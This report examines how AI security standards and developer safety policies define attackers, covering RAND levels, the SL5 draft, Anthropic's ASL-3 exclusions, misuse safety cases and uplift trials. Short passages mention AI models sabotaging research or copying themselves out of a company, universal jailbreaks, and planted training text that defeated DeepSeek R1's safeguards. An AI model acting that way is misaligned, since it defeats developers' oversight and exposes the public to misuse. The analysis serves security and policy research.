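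The 2026 study's 20 experts rated human-intelligence routes as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. In the 2024 scores for weights, bribery and extortion both scored 1 at OC1 and OC2. Some of the change is due to the asset, because an employee can give away an idea by accident but not terabytes of weights. The method may also contribute, because the 2026 experts answered yes or no and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score in 2026 may therefore mean that experts widely agreed an attack was feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant the attack had a high chance of success.

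Even with that caution, the finding limits how useful capability tiers are. If an amateur and an intelligence agency can both learn a secret by listening to a talkative engineer, a claim of security against OC2 requires much the same precaution against such leaks as a claim of security against OC5. The levels still distinguish attackers who could bug the office from those who couldn't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that exposed passwords, configuration errors and compromised open-source software were within reach of OC1 attackers, mainly because of defenders' mistakes.

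An attacker's ability to steal an insight is also separate from its ability to use it. A stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without chips, data and engineers, though the thief could sell it to a company that has all three. A developer that defends against amateurs but not well-funded rivals might lose an insight to an amateur and find a rival using it a month later.

To separate security for weights from security for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 and added ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. A company might aim for both WSL4 and ISL2, so "SL4" alone is now ambiguous. The higher insight levels restrict people more than machines. ISL5 includes travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on the protected insights. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth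 their cost, while most experts from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND had presented SL5 as an aspiration and listed measures for it, some of which nobody had yet developed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to develop the missing measures for hardware, software, staffing and buildings, so that the United States could secure AI systems against the most capable states if that became strategically important.

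The SL5 Task Force, a separate group founded in March 2025, has begun writing the requirements for SL5. It wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page on the Institute for Security and Technology's site, presents a draft technical standard and a roadmap as the group's main products. Version 0.1 of the standard is dated March 2026. Its acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief as contributors, which doesn't commit them or their companies to its contents.

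*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its attacker from OC5, which covers operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and access built up over decades. It describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. RAND's wording was "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", so the draft describes what the system might do rather than what someone might claim about it, though "could plausibly" is still much weaker than "likely".

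The requirements rarely depend on who is attacking. Thiergart and colleagues wrote them as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. They call for a network with no outside connections and, within it, "weight enclaves" for the few systems that need direct access to the weights. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. If the limit were one megabit per second (an invented figure), stealing a two-terabyte model would take about six months, whether the attacker was a criminal or an intelligence service.

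Such a network suits a company that uses its best models internally, and the draft's main example is a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. It is less useful for models that serve the public over the internet. RAND had already said that protecting such models at SL5 would need more research.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as insiders if they might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. Such an attacker doesn't fit easily on RAND's scale, because a misaligned model has no budget or staff of its own, though it may have an insider's access and an expert's skill. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to work against misaligned models too, and they leave measures specific to such models to later versions.

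The draft acknowledges large gaps. It leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect training data an adversary has planted, whether encryption can protect long-distance links between data centres from a state, and whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government powers. A company that can't vet them well enough could implement everything else in the standard and still be unable to support an OC5 claim on its own.

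Work on the lower levels is also under way. NIST (2026) listed a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" in the agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security. The same session included a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 requirements, with the phrase "Nation-State Secure" data centres in its title. That phrase identifies the attacker as a nation-state, whereas OC5 is defined by people, time, money and access.

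## The attackers named in AI developers' safety policies

Most leading AI developers publish a safety policy that says which dangerous abilities in a model would lead them to add safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. Readers also need to know which attackers the safeguards should stop. Few companies use RAND's levels to specify this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own unusually detailed description of these attackers in 2024 and 2025, but has since dropped it.

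### Anthropic's ASL-3 exclusions

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard for preventing misuse of the running service and a security standard for preventing theft of the model weights. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security required measures that made the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic then specified which attackers it meant.

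| Attackers | In scope? | What Anthropic specified besides identity |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | Yes | Nothing |
| State-sponsored programmes | Yes | They use broad, untargeted techniques and no new attack chains |
| State-sponsored programmes | No | They target Anthropic specifically, for example through new attack chains or by compromising an insider |
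| About ten non-state actors | No | They have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attack chains that use zero-days |
| Employees | Yes | They have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process the weights |
| Employees | No | They have such access or can request it, or a state has compromised them |

(An attack chain is a series of steps in which each one opens the way to the next.)

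Anthropic classifies attackers by identity alone only in the first row. In the others, it had to add a condition about targeting, technique, resources or access. A state programme can be covered or excluded depending on how it attacks, which is close to RAND's practice of rating operations instead of attackers.

It is still hard to tell whether some attacks are in scope. If an intelligence service sends a plain phishing email to three Anthropic engineers, the words "specifically target us" exclude the attack, but the lack of a new attack chain suggests that it belongs in scope. An outsider also could not tell whether a particular ransomware gang was among the ten non-state actors, because the policy described them by capability and did not name them or explain how they were counted. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic left the interpretation to its chief executive or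 its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

Anthropic also shortened the list when summarising it. The same document's executive summary refers to "non-state attackers". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied Claude Opus 4, the first model released under ASL-3, refers to "non-state threat actors". Both labels are inaccurate, because the standard covered some state programmes and excluded about ten non-state groups and every employee who could access the weights.

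Anthropic said it excluded the strongest groups because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It did not cite the difficulty of stopping them as a reason.

### Employees who can reach the weights

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, from May 2025, excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised, a much larger group.

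Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" risk by the person's access rather than their skill. Under this definition, a junior engineer who could request an hour on a system that processes the weights was a sophisticated risk, while a gifted hacker in the sales department who couldn't request that access was a "basic" one.

In its public log of versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" of a footnote. The changelog inside the policy explains the change separately for the two dangers that required ASL-3 security. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk.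 For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because one employee who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards at once. Anthropic did at least record the change and its reasons, so outsiders can dispute them.

The revision also made the standard's coverage of outside criminals less certain. The March wording covered an attack in which a cybercrime group bribes a researcher to copy the weights, since no state was involved. Under the May wording the group is in scope but the researcher is not, and the policy doesn't make clear whether the attack is covered. By RAND's scores, this is one of the likelier ways for such a group to succeed. RAND's SL3 explicitly includes insiders, so it differs from ASL-3 despite the shared number.

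Defences still apply to attackers whom a security claim excludes. The measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Both would hinder a dishonest researcher, though Anthropic did not claim they would stop one.

### The policy after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not list which attackers are in or out of scope. Anthropic explains that it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe what argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address".

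Anthropic still uses the term "ASL-3" for the protections it already has, and it commits to keeping them at least as strong. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that this commitment holds whatever competitors do. But the July policy doesn't restate which attackers ASL-3 excludes, so readers have to consult the 2025 documents.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It names attackers mostly in the recommendations, and they get stronger as the models do:

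- If a model could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, the developer should argue that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also take precautions against opportunistic theft.
- If a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security close to RAND's SL4.
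- If a model could automate AI research, the argument should cover every team of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

The last recommendation covers the states and privileged employees that Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3, but only as advice to the industry. For the middle case, Anthropic makes a more modest promise of protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. It does not promise in this document to stop "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors".

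The recommendations also introduce a new kind of exclusion. Anthropic would set security against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", and members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This is an identity criterion, since a company's or country's skill and budget can't be inferred from its membership. Its advantage over "enemy" or "state actor" is that anyone could look up the members in advance. However, members might cheat, as states do when they spy on countries with which they have signed agreements. Unless the regime could detect theft, excluding members would leave the weights least protected against those that cheat.

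### Zhang's survey of twelve policies

The broadest comparison of developers' wording is Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. It is a master's capstone from Tsinghua University, so it carries less weight than a peer-reviewed study, but its main table consists of verbatim quotations with page numbers, which readers can check. Zhang took the twelve developers that had published safety policies by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of an attacker connected with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He found none at Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia or xAI. The table gives a selection from seven of the others.

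| Developer and date of policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as a person with undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| G42, February 2025 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
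| Magic, July 2024 | "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | "malicious expert actor"; a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors"; "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Something that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "medium-skilled" actors with, for example, a STEM education; experts with a PhD in a related field | Low-skilled actors; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
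| OpenAI, April 2025 | "'novice' actors"; "an expert"; "non-state actors"; "terrorists" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

A minority of the entries are pure identity labels. Most rate skill or resources, as a capability tier does, but use adjectives that no common scale defines. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" background, while Microsoft gives a STEM education as an example of medium skill. Two companies could therefore test the same volunteers and report results for different kinds of attacker.

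Zhang makes a similar complaint, asking what makes somebody an expert or an actor "well-resourced", and what separates medium skill from low. The answers affect how a company tests its models. Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The right number of attempts depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has, so an evaluator told only that the attacker is a "terrorist" can't choose between five and a hundred. Zhang notes that several of the companies with the vaguest descriptions of attackers also say their tests should be realistic.

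His selection is broad and includes phrases that don't describe an attacker, which matters when reading his results. For G42, an Emirati technology company, he includes "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage", which is a list of techniques. Meta's cyber entry is a measure of the effort a task takes, presumably finding software flaws, much like the measure in the Common Criteria. His selection also covers the policies only as they stood at his cut-off date. Anthropic changed one of the phrases he quotes five weeks later, before he submitted the capstone, and other companies may have revised theirs too.

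Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have largely not published descriptions of attackers, and he names DeepSeek and Minimax as examples. Claims about preventing theft don't apply to such models, and developers can't monitor users or withdraw access after release, so their assumptions about attackers have to be right beforehand.

### An undergraduate, a terrorist and an OC3 group

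Zhang's table includes a policy from Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. It describes a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Few students have $1 million to spend on computing, but this is the most testable description in the table. A company could recruit strong students, give them the model, the budget and three months, and have them attack a replica of a power station's control system. The testers would still have to decide what "talented" and "substantial" mean.

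The figures also don't match any single level of RAND's scale. The student has an OC3 budget but works alone, as attackers do at OC2. Replacing Magic's sentence with "an OC3 attacker" would lose the combination of modest skill and a lot of computing that makes the sentence useful for judging an AI model.

OpenAI described attackers in several ways at once. It defined "novice" actors as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is a rough statement of capability. "Terrorists" and "non-state actors" are identity labels, and a terrorist may be a teenager or a trained chemist with a laboratory. "Unilateral actors" is even harder to interpret, because on its own it could mean a student working alone or a government acting without its allies. "Professional hackers" names an occupation, which implies some skill, but people who hack for a living vary enormously in ability.

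Of the developers Zhang quotes, only Google DeepMind used one of RAND's levels. It argued that the "low to medium resourced actors" whom a model would help most with such weapons are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of RAND OC3 groups". Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company. The reasoning is that someone who needs a model's help to make a weapon probably can't also steal the model's weights from Google.

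Because the sentence cites RAND's level, a reader can look it up and find a problem. OC3 includes insiders, so a laboratory technician with a grudge, no savings and permission to use the weights is both a low-resourced actor and an OC3 threat. Google DeepMind's reasoning is sound for outsiders but not for this technician. The gap would have been harder to find if the company had written "unlikely to pose a threat at the level of serious criminals".

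### How "state programs" left Anthropic's threshold

A policy's capability thresholds also describe the people a model would have to help before the company added safeguards. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". In 2025 Anthropic said that it assessed this by assuming attackers who had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start, and by comparing what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. These criteria apply whether or not the attackers are terrorists, and an experimenter could recruit people who meet them.

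The upper threshold originally named a type of attacker. From March 2025 it concerned the ability to help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". An appendix described this more concretely as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A company can hire entry-level biologists for a test, but it is much less likely to be able to measure a secret state programme for comparison.

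According to Zhang, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that the model would help such state programmes. In the sentence he quotes, Anthropic makes a milder statement, that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". He also reports that expert testers regarded the model as a force multiplier for research but thought it could not produce truly novel insights.

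In 2025, Anthropic left the strongest state programmes out of its security standard because it expected testing to show that its models would not help them much. If tests can no longer show that, the exclusion needs another justification.

By April 2026 the policy's example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and no longer mentioned a state. On 26 May Anthropic changed the threshold again. In the July version, a model crosses it if a "well-resourced team" could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and spread a new weapon that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A footnote gives the example of "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that are realistic for actual attackers.

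The threshold now depends on money, staff and scarce expertise, and it would apply equally to a ministry, a cult or a company. For someone designing a test, this is clearly an improvement on "state programs". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 presented the May change as a clarification. But the change may also have raised the threshold. A model that gave an expert-backed team a great deal of help, without replacing a world-leading specialist, might have crossed the April threshold but not the current one.

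### When a regulator reads the policy

Vague descriptions of attackers mattered less when these policies were purely voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that now refer to the policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

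The Code requires a signatory to set a security goal that names the threat actors its security measures should stop. Signatories therefore can't leave the attackers unnamed, as Zhang found four companies had done. How much this helps depends on how they describe the attackers. A developer that named "non-state actors" would tell the AI Office little about how strong its security must be, and after a theft both sides would have to identify the thief to know whether the goal covered the attack. If the developer instead named operations up to OC3, and said whether that included employees with access to the weights, the AI Office could ask about the size of its test teams straight away.

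Developers don't have a strong record of volunteering such precision. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same number of companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. The scoring involved judgment, and it measured whether the document contained a commitment, not how secure the company is.

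### The case for a short label

Developers have decent reasons to write only "non-state actors". Directors, customers and journalists read these policies, and most of them roughly know what the phrase means, while hardly any could say what OC3 is. Anthropic's 2025 list was more accurate than its summary, but it took two dense paragraphs and a footnote, and a hurried reader would probably have remembered only "non-state".

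Precision might also help attackers by showing them where the protection ends. For a related reason, Anthropic in 2025 withheld details of the threats it had prioritised, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". It treated its list of worrying chemical and biological capabilities as sensitive, and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also described its planned security controls in general terms to avoid weakening them.

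This argument is convincing for weapon recipes and alarm systems but much less so for descriptions of attackers. An intelligence service knows its own budget, and it can tell that a claim doesn't cover it as easily from the words "non-state actors" as from an exclusion of "OC4 and above". The disclosure most likely to help a thief was probably the footnote on insiders, which Anthropic published in full. Employees with access to the weights could learn from it that the standard wasn't built to stop them.

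A company can also use a short label in public and give the precise definition to a smaller group of readers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, leaves the number of attackers out of its public rule, though its inspectors presumably know it. Anthropic's current policy allows something similar. The company may redact its public risk reports for safety reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. When it commissions a full external review, the reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons.

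## Leaving attackers out of a misuse safety case

Safety policies describe in general terms which attackers worry a developer. In a misuse safety case, the developer argues that people who try to misuse one specific model will add no more than a tolerable amount of harm. Such an argument usually leaves out some attackers, and there are two different reasons to leave them out.

In their account of Google DeepMind's approach, Shah and colleagues supply most of what a misuse safety case needs, but they concede that the last step, relating red-team results to overall risk, needs more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to supply that step in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, using a worked example about a hypothetical developer. Three of the six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

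### From a harm to a remaining risk

To begin the argument, specialists narrow a broad danger, such as cyber offence, to one pathway, such as writing a computer virus. The developer then sets a limit on the expected harm, for instance in deaths per year. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model is capable enough to help with the chosen pathway, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable, and the safety case depends on the safeguards.

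The example concerns misuse attempts by "novices", whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts estimate how many attempts happen in a year and how long the novices would keep trying.

The third step is to estimate uplift, which is how much the model increases an actor's chance of causing harm compared with the means the actor already had. Experts judge a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work, first with no AI assistant and then with a model without safeguards. Shah and colleagues also measure capability "relative to existing tools", but they explain that this is hard because it would be unethical to let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. Evaluators instead use stand-ins such as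 multiple-choice questions about the process.

Next, the developer estimates how much the safeguards reduce the risk. In the example, these include training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and cash rewards for anyone who reports a way to bypass the safeguards. The red team tries to get answers to a prepared set of harmful requests, and each tester's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to their time spent. A separate team measures how long that takes.

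Clymer and colleagues treat the safeguards as a delay. If a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*),

where *p* is the chance of success after the time in brackets. With invented numbers, suppose that a novice using the unguarded model makes two requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 100 days. If getting those 200 requests past the safeguards takes 60 days, the same 5% now takes 160 days. Perhaps 30 novices in a hundred would persist for 100 days but only ten for 160, so fewer reach that point.

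The remaining risk is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success, where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, and the average runs over the times that novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates this for the guarded model and for a world without the model, and the difference is the model's uplift in expected damage. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, which looks like a misprint.)

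The safeguards in this calculation work by delaying people until they give up. A salaried team will not give up over an extra 60 days, and a large team can divide the work. The method could still produce a number for such a team, but the estimated benefit of the safeguards would be much smaller.

### Which attackers each account covers

Shah and colleagues have the widest scope. They leave the choice of which actors and motives matter for each danger to threat modelling, the study of how harm might come about. They also consider attacks through the ordinary interface, through a service that lets customers train the model further on their own data, and through theft of the weights. They classify an AI system acting against its developer's wishes as misalignment and treat it separately.

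The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps: state the requirements, plan the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The Institute calls it "valuable" for the stated requirements to include the threat actors and any assumptions. The document doesn't name any actors itself, which is reasonable in guidance meant for many kinds of threat. But it leaves out safeguards against model theft, so a developer who followed only these steps would have no argument about anyone able to copy the weights.

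Clymer and colleagues have the narrowest scope, though their main claim, that the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level", covers everyone. The restriction is in a supporting claim, which appears in two versions. In the executive summary, it says that the assistant can pose risks of the relevant kind only by "helping novice actors". In the full safety case, the corresponding claim limits the pathway to harm and doesn't mention novices. The only evidence listed for that claim is experts' assessment of capability tests.

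Only that one assessment therefore justifies excluding everyone except novices. If the experts are wrong about trained biologists, the main claim can be false even if the red team made no mistakes. A developer could make the main claim safer by stating only that the assistant does not add more than the set amount of risk *from novices*.

The example also excludes attackers in its evidence for other claims. Its claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests partly on the judgement that no actor "outside of the developer" seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That excludes thieves because of their presumed motives and skill, and it doesn't address employees. Elsewhere, Clymer and colleagues dismiss tampering with the training data because nobody who might do it is plausibly motivated to help novices develop pathogens. But a tamperer doesn't need that motive. The researcher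 whose planted text gave users a way around DeepSeek R1's safeguards didn't have to share the aims of everyone who might use it.

The paper's definition also equates "novice" with the identity label "lone wolf", but a lone attacker can be an expert, such as a professor of virology.

The focus on novices is common. The Frontier Model Forum found, in an issue brief on biosafety thresholds, that developers' published thresholds typically concern how much a model helps people "with limited scientific expertise" compared with the other resources available to them. There are sensible reasons for this focus, since there are far more novices than experts and a model has more to teach them, but they don't justify ignoring experts.

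### Two reasons to leave somebody out

A developer may exclude an attacker because the safeguards would not stop them, or because the model would add little to what they can already do. The first reason depends on the attacker's skill at defeating safeguards, and the second on their prior expertise in the harmful field. Zhang lists technical sophistication and prior domain knowledge as separate attributes.

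Mara and Ivo, two invented people, have each decided to make a biological weapon. Mara tests software for a living and is extremely good at getting AI models to answer questions they should refuse, but she has never worked in a laboratory. Ivo spent thirty years as a microbiologist and uses a chatbot only to write letters. The chances of success below are also invented.

| | Mara | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
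| Skill at defeating safeguards | High | None |
| Expertise in biology | None | High |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| With the unguarded model | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| With the guarded model | 0.5% | 2.1% |

A developer could leave Mara out because the safeguards barely slow her down, but not because the model adds little to the danger, since it multiplies her chance of success by five. Ivo is much more dangerous than Mara, but a developer could leave him out because he would be nearly as dangerous without the model. Weak safeguards wouldn't be a reason to leave him out, since ordinary refusals would stop him.

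Mara has no experience in the harmful field and, let us say, less than $30,000, so she is a novice under the definition by Clymer and colleagues. Their safety case therefore covers her, but not Ivo. It requires red-team members to be more competent than novices "on average". A test could meet that requirement and still underestimate her.

If a developer leaves out an attacker because its safeguards would not stop them, it has admitted to a risk that its safety case doesn't address, and a reader should ask how else that risk will be reduced, whether by tighter access, a weaker model, or no release. If it leaves them out because the model would help them little, a reader should ask for evidence of that.

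Readers can't tell from the phrase "state actors" which question to ask. One country might have a superb hacking agency and no weapons scientists, while another has an old biological weapons programme and hardly any hackers. A safety case that "does not cover state actors" leaves out both. The first country is a larger version of Mara and the second a larger version of Ivo. A third might have both kinds of skill, in which case even a small uplift could matter, as the arithmetic below shows. The developer might also argue, as the US nuclear regulator did, that dealing with hostile states is the government's job, but assigning responsibility for the risk doesn't reduce it.

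#### How the two kinds of skill interact

The two kinds of skill vary independently, but they interact. Shah and colleagues mention attackers who split a harmful request into many questions that each look harmless. Someone who knows the field is better able to do this because they know which pieces they need. Ivo might therefore get more out of a guarded model than his clumsiness with computers suggests.

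Skill at defeating safeguards is also much easier to pass on than laboratory experience. If Mara finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, every novice gains her advantage at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep testing after release. Its red team looks for jailbreaks online and on black markets, and buys any that a novice could afford. In their simulation, risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, because misuse attempts take time, and the developer has promised to act within one month. The delay could be shorter with other inputs. They also say that their approach is hard to justify for dangers where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

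Expertise can also stop being a reason to exclude an attacker. Ivo's exclusion holds for a model that knows less than he does. A later model might solve problems that he can't, and his 2.1% could become 5% even if his own abilities stay the same. An exclusion based on low uplift therefore applies to a particular model and should expire when the developer releases the next one.

Some developers may deliberately loosen the safeguards for Ivo. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes the model's restrictions. Ivo's career suits him to such a programme, and once admitted he would no longer need Mara's skill. The paper also recommends judging safeguards separately for each way a developer offers a model, and sketches "safeguard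 levels" for deciding whether those safeguards are adequate against different threat actors.

### The risk as a sum over classes of actor

The method that Clymer and colleagues apply to novices extends to other actors by addition. For each class *c*, let *N* be the number of attempts a year, Δ*p* the added chance of success (the chance with the guarded model minus the chance without it), and *H* the harm from one success. The risk that the model adds is then

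Δ*R* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *N<sub>c</sub>* × Δ*p<sub>c</sub>* × *H<sub>c</sub>*.

All the numbers in this table are invented, and the developer's limit is 100 expected deaths a year.

| Class | Attempts a year | Chance without the model | Chance with the guarded model | Added chance | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary novices | 200 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 20 |
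| Novices skilled at defeating safeguards | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Trained specialists working alone | 2 | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 10 |
| State programmes | 0.1 | 20% | 21% | 1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Total | | | | | | 150 |

The model exceeds the limit. If the developer declares state programmes out of scope, the total falls to 50 and the model passes comfortably, even though the model, its safeguards and the world have not changed.

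The model helps the state programmes least in relative terms, multiplying their chance of success by 1.05 and that of the skilled novices by five. The state programmes still contribute five times as many deaths as the skilled novices, because they start with a high chance of success and cause much more harm when they succeed. The claim that "the model gives only a marginal benefit to sophisticated actors" can therefore be true and still leave out the largest number in the table.

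Suppose instead that tests showed an added chance for state programmes of only 0.01 percentage points. Their row would contribute one death a year, and the total would be 51. The developer would not need to exclude the row. It could report the small number and explain where it came from. Excluding a row changes the total substantially only when the row is large, which is when a reader most needs to see it.

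Nobody knows what to put in the state row, but a range would express that better than leaving the row out. An attempt every ten years, a 20% chance and 100,000 deaths are guesses, and a careful author may prefer to omit them to avoid false precision. Zhang notes that even the baseline, what an actor could do without the model, is often difficult to establish. A state's baseline might include its own AI models, which would reduce the added chance to almost nothing. If the added chance is between zero and 1%, the total is between 50 and 150, and readers can see that the decision depends on the state row.

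The novice rows are also uncertain, because both the sum above and the example by Clymer and colleagues assume that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. Shah and colleagues expect capable AI to increase the incentive to attack and to widen the pool of people able to cause severe harm. If the model raised ordinary novices' attempts from 200 to 300 a year, the expected deaths from their attacks would rise from 200 a year (200 × 0.1% × 1,000) to 330 (300 × 0.11% × 1,000). The increase would be 130 deaths a year instead of 20, mostly because of the extra attempts.

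If Mara's method spread to all 200 ordinary novices, each would gain 0.4 percentage points and the row would add 800 deaths. This could happen quickly, whereas most of the other numbers would change slowly. That is a good reason for the attention safety cases give to novices, but not for deleting the other rows.

Clymer and colleagues call their own version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and think it is better than no model. They suggest choosing pessimistic inputs, while warning that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms. But pessimistic numbers for novices can't compensate for leaving out a class of attackers, because the missing row could be larger than all the others.

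### Two trials on novices

Researchers have measured the added chance most directly for people without expertise, through uplift trials that compare participants with and without access to an AI model. Two trials published in 2026 gave results that seem to conflict.

Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices on biology tasks in a physical laboratory. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. In the other trial, a different Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI gave novices biology tasks that tested knowledge and reasoning and needed no laboratory. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

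Both results can be right, because a model may explain a procedure well to someone who then fails to carry it out. The laboratory trial measured something closer to the harm itself, so a developer estimating a novice's chance of making a weapon should give it more weight than a knowledge test. The trial found no significant gain, but it could have missed a real one. If 153 people divide into two equal groups and 20% succeed without the model, the trial has only about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that doubles the rate to 40%, and it would usually miss a much smaller effect. Developers have also released stronger models since mid-2025.

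Neither result is evidence about experts. Accuracy can't quadruple for anyone who already answers more than a quarter of the questions correctly, such as a specialist who gets 70% right. In the laboratory trial, the novices may have failed because they lacked manual skill, which Ivo has. Good advice that didn't help them might help Ivo, or he might already know it. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no participants like him.

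These trials are even less informative about state programmes. Each participant represents an individual beginner, whereas a programme has teams, equipment and years to work, and its members can make up for one another's weaknesses. Researchers can't recruit state weapons programmes for a trial. They could run one with experienced biologists, but by the same calculation as before, they would need roughly 25,000 people in each group to detect an increase from 20% to 21%.

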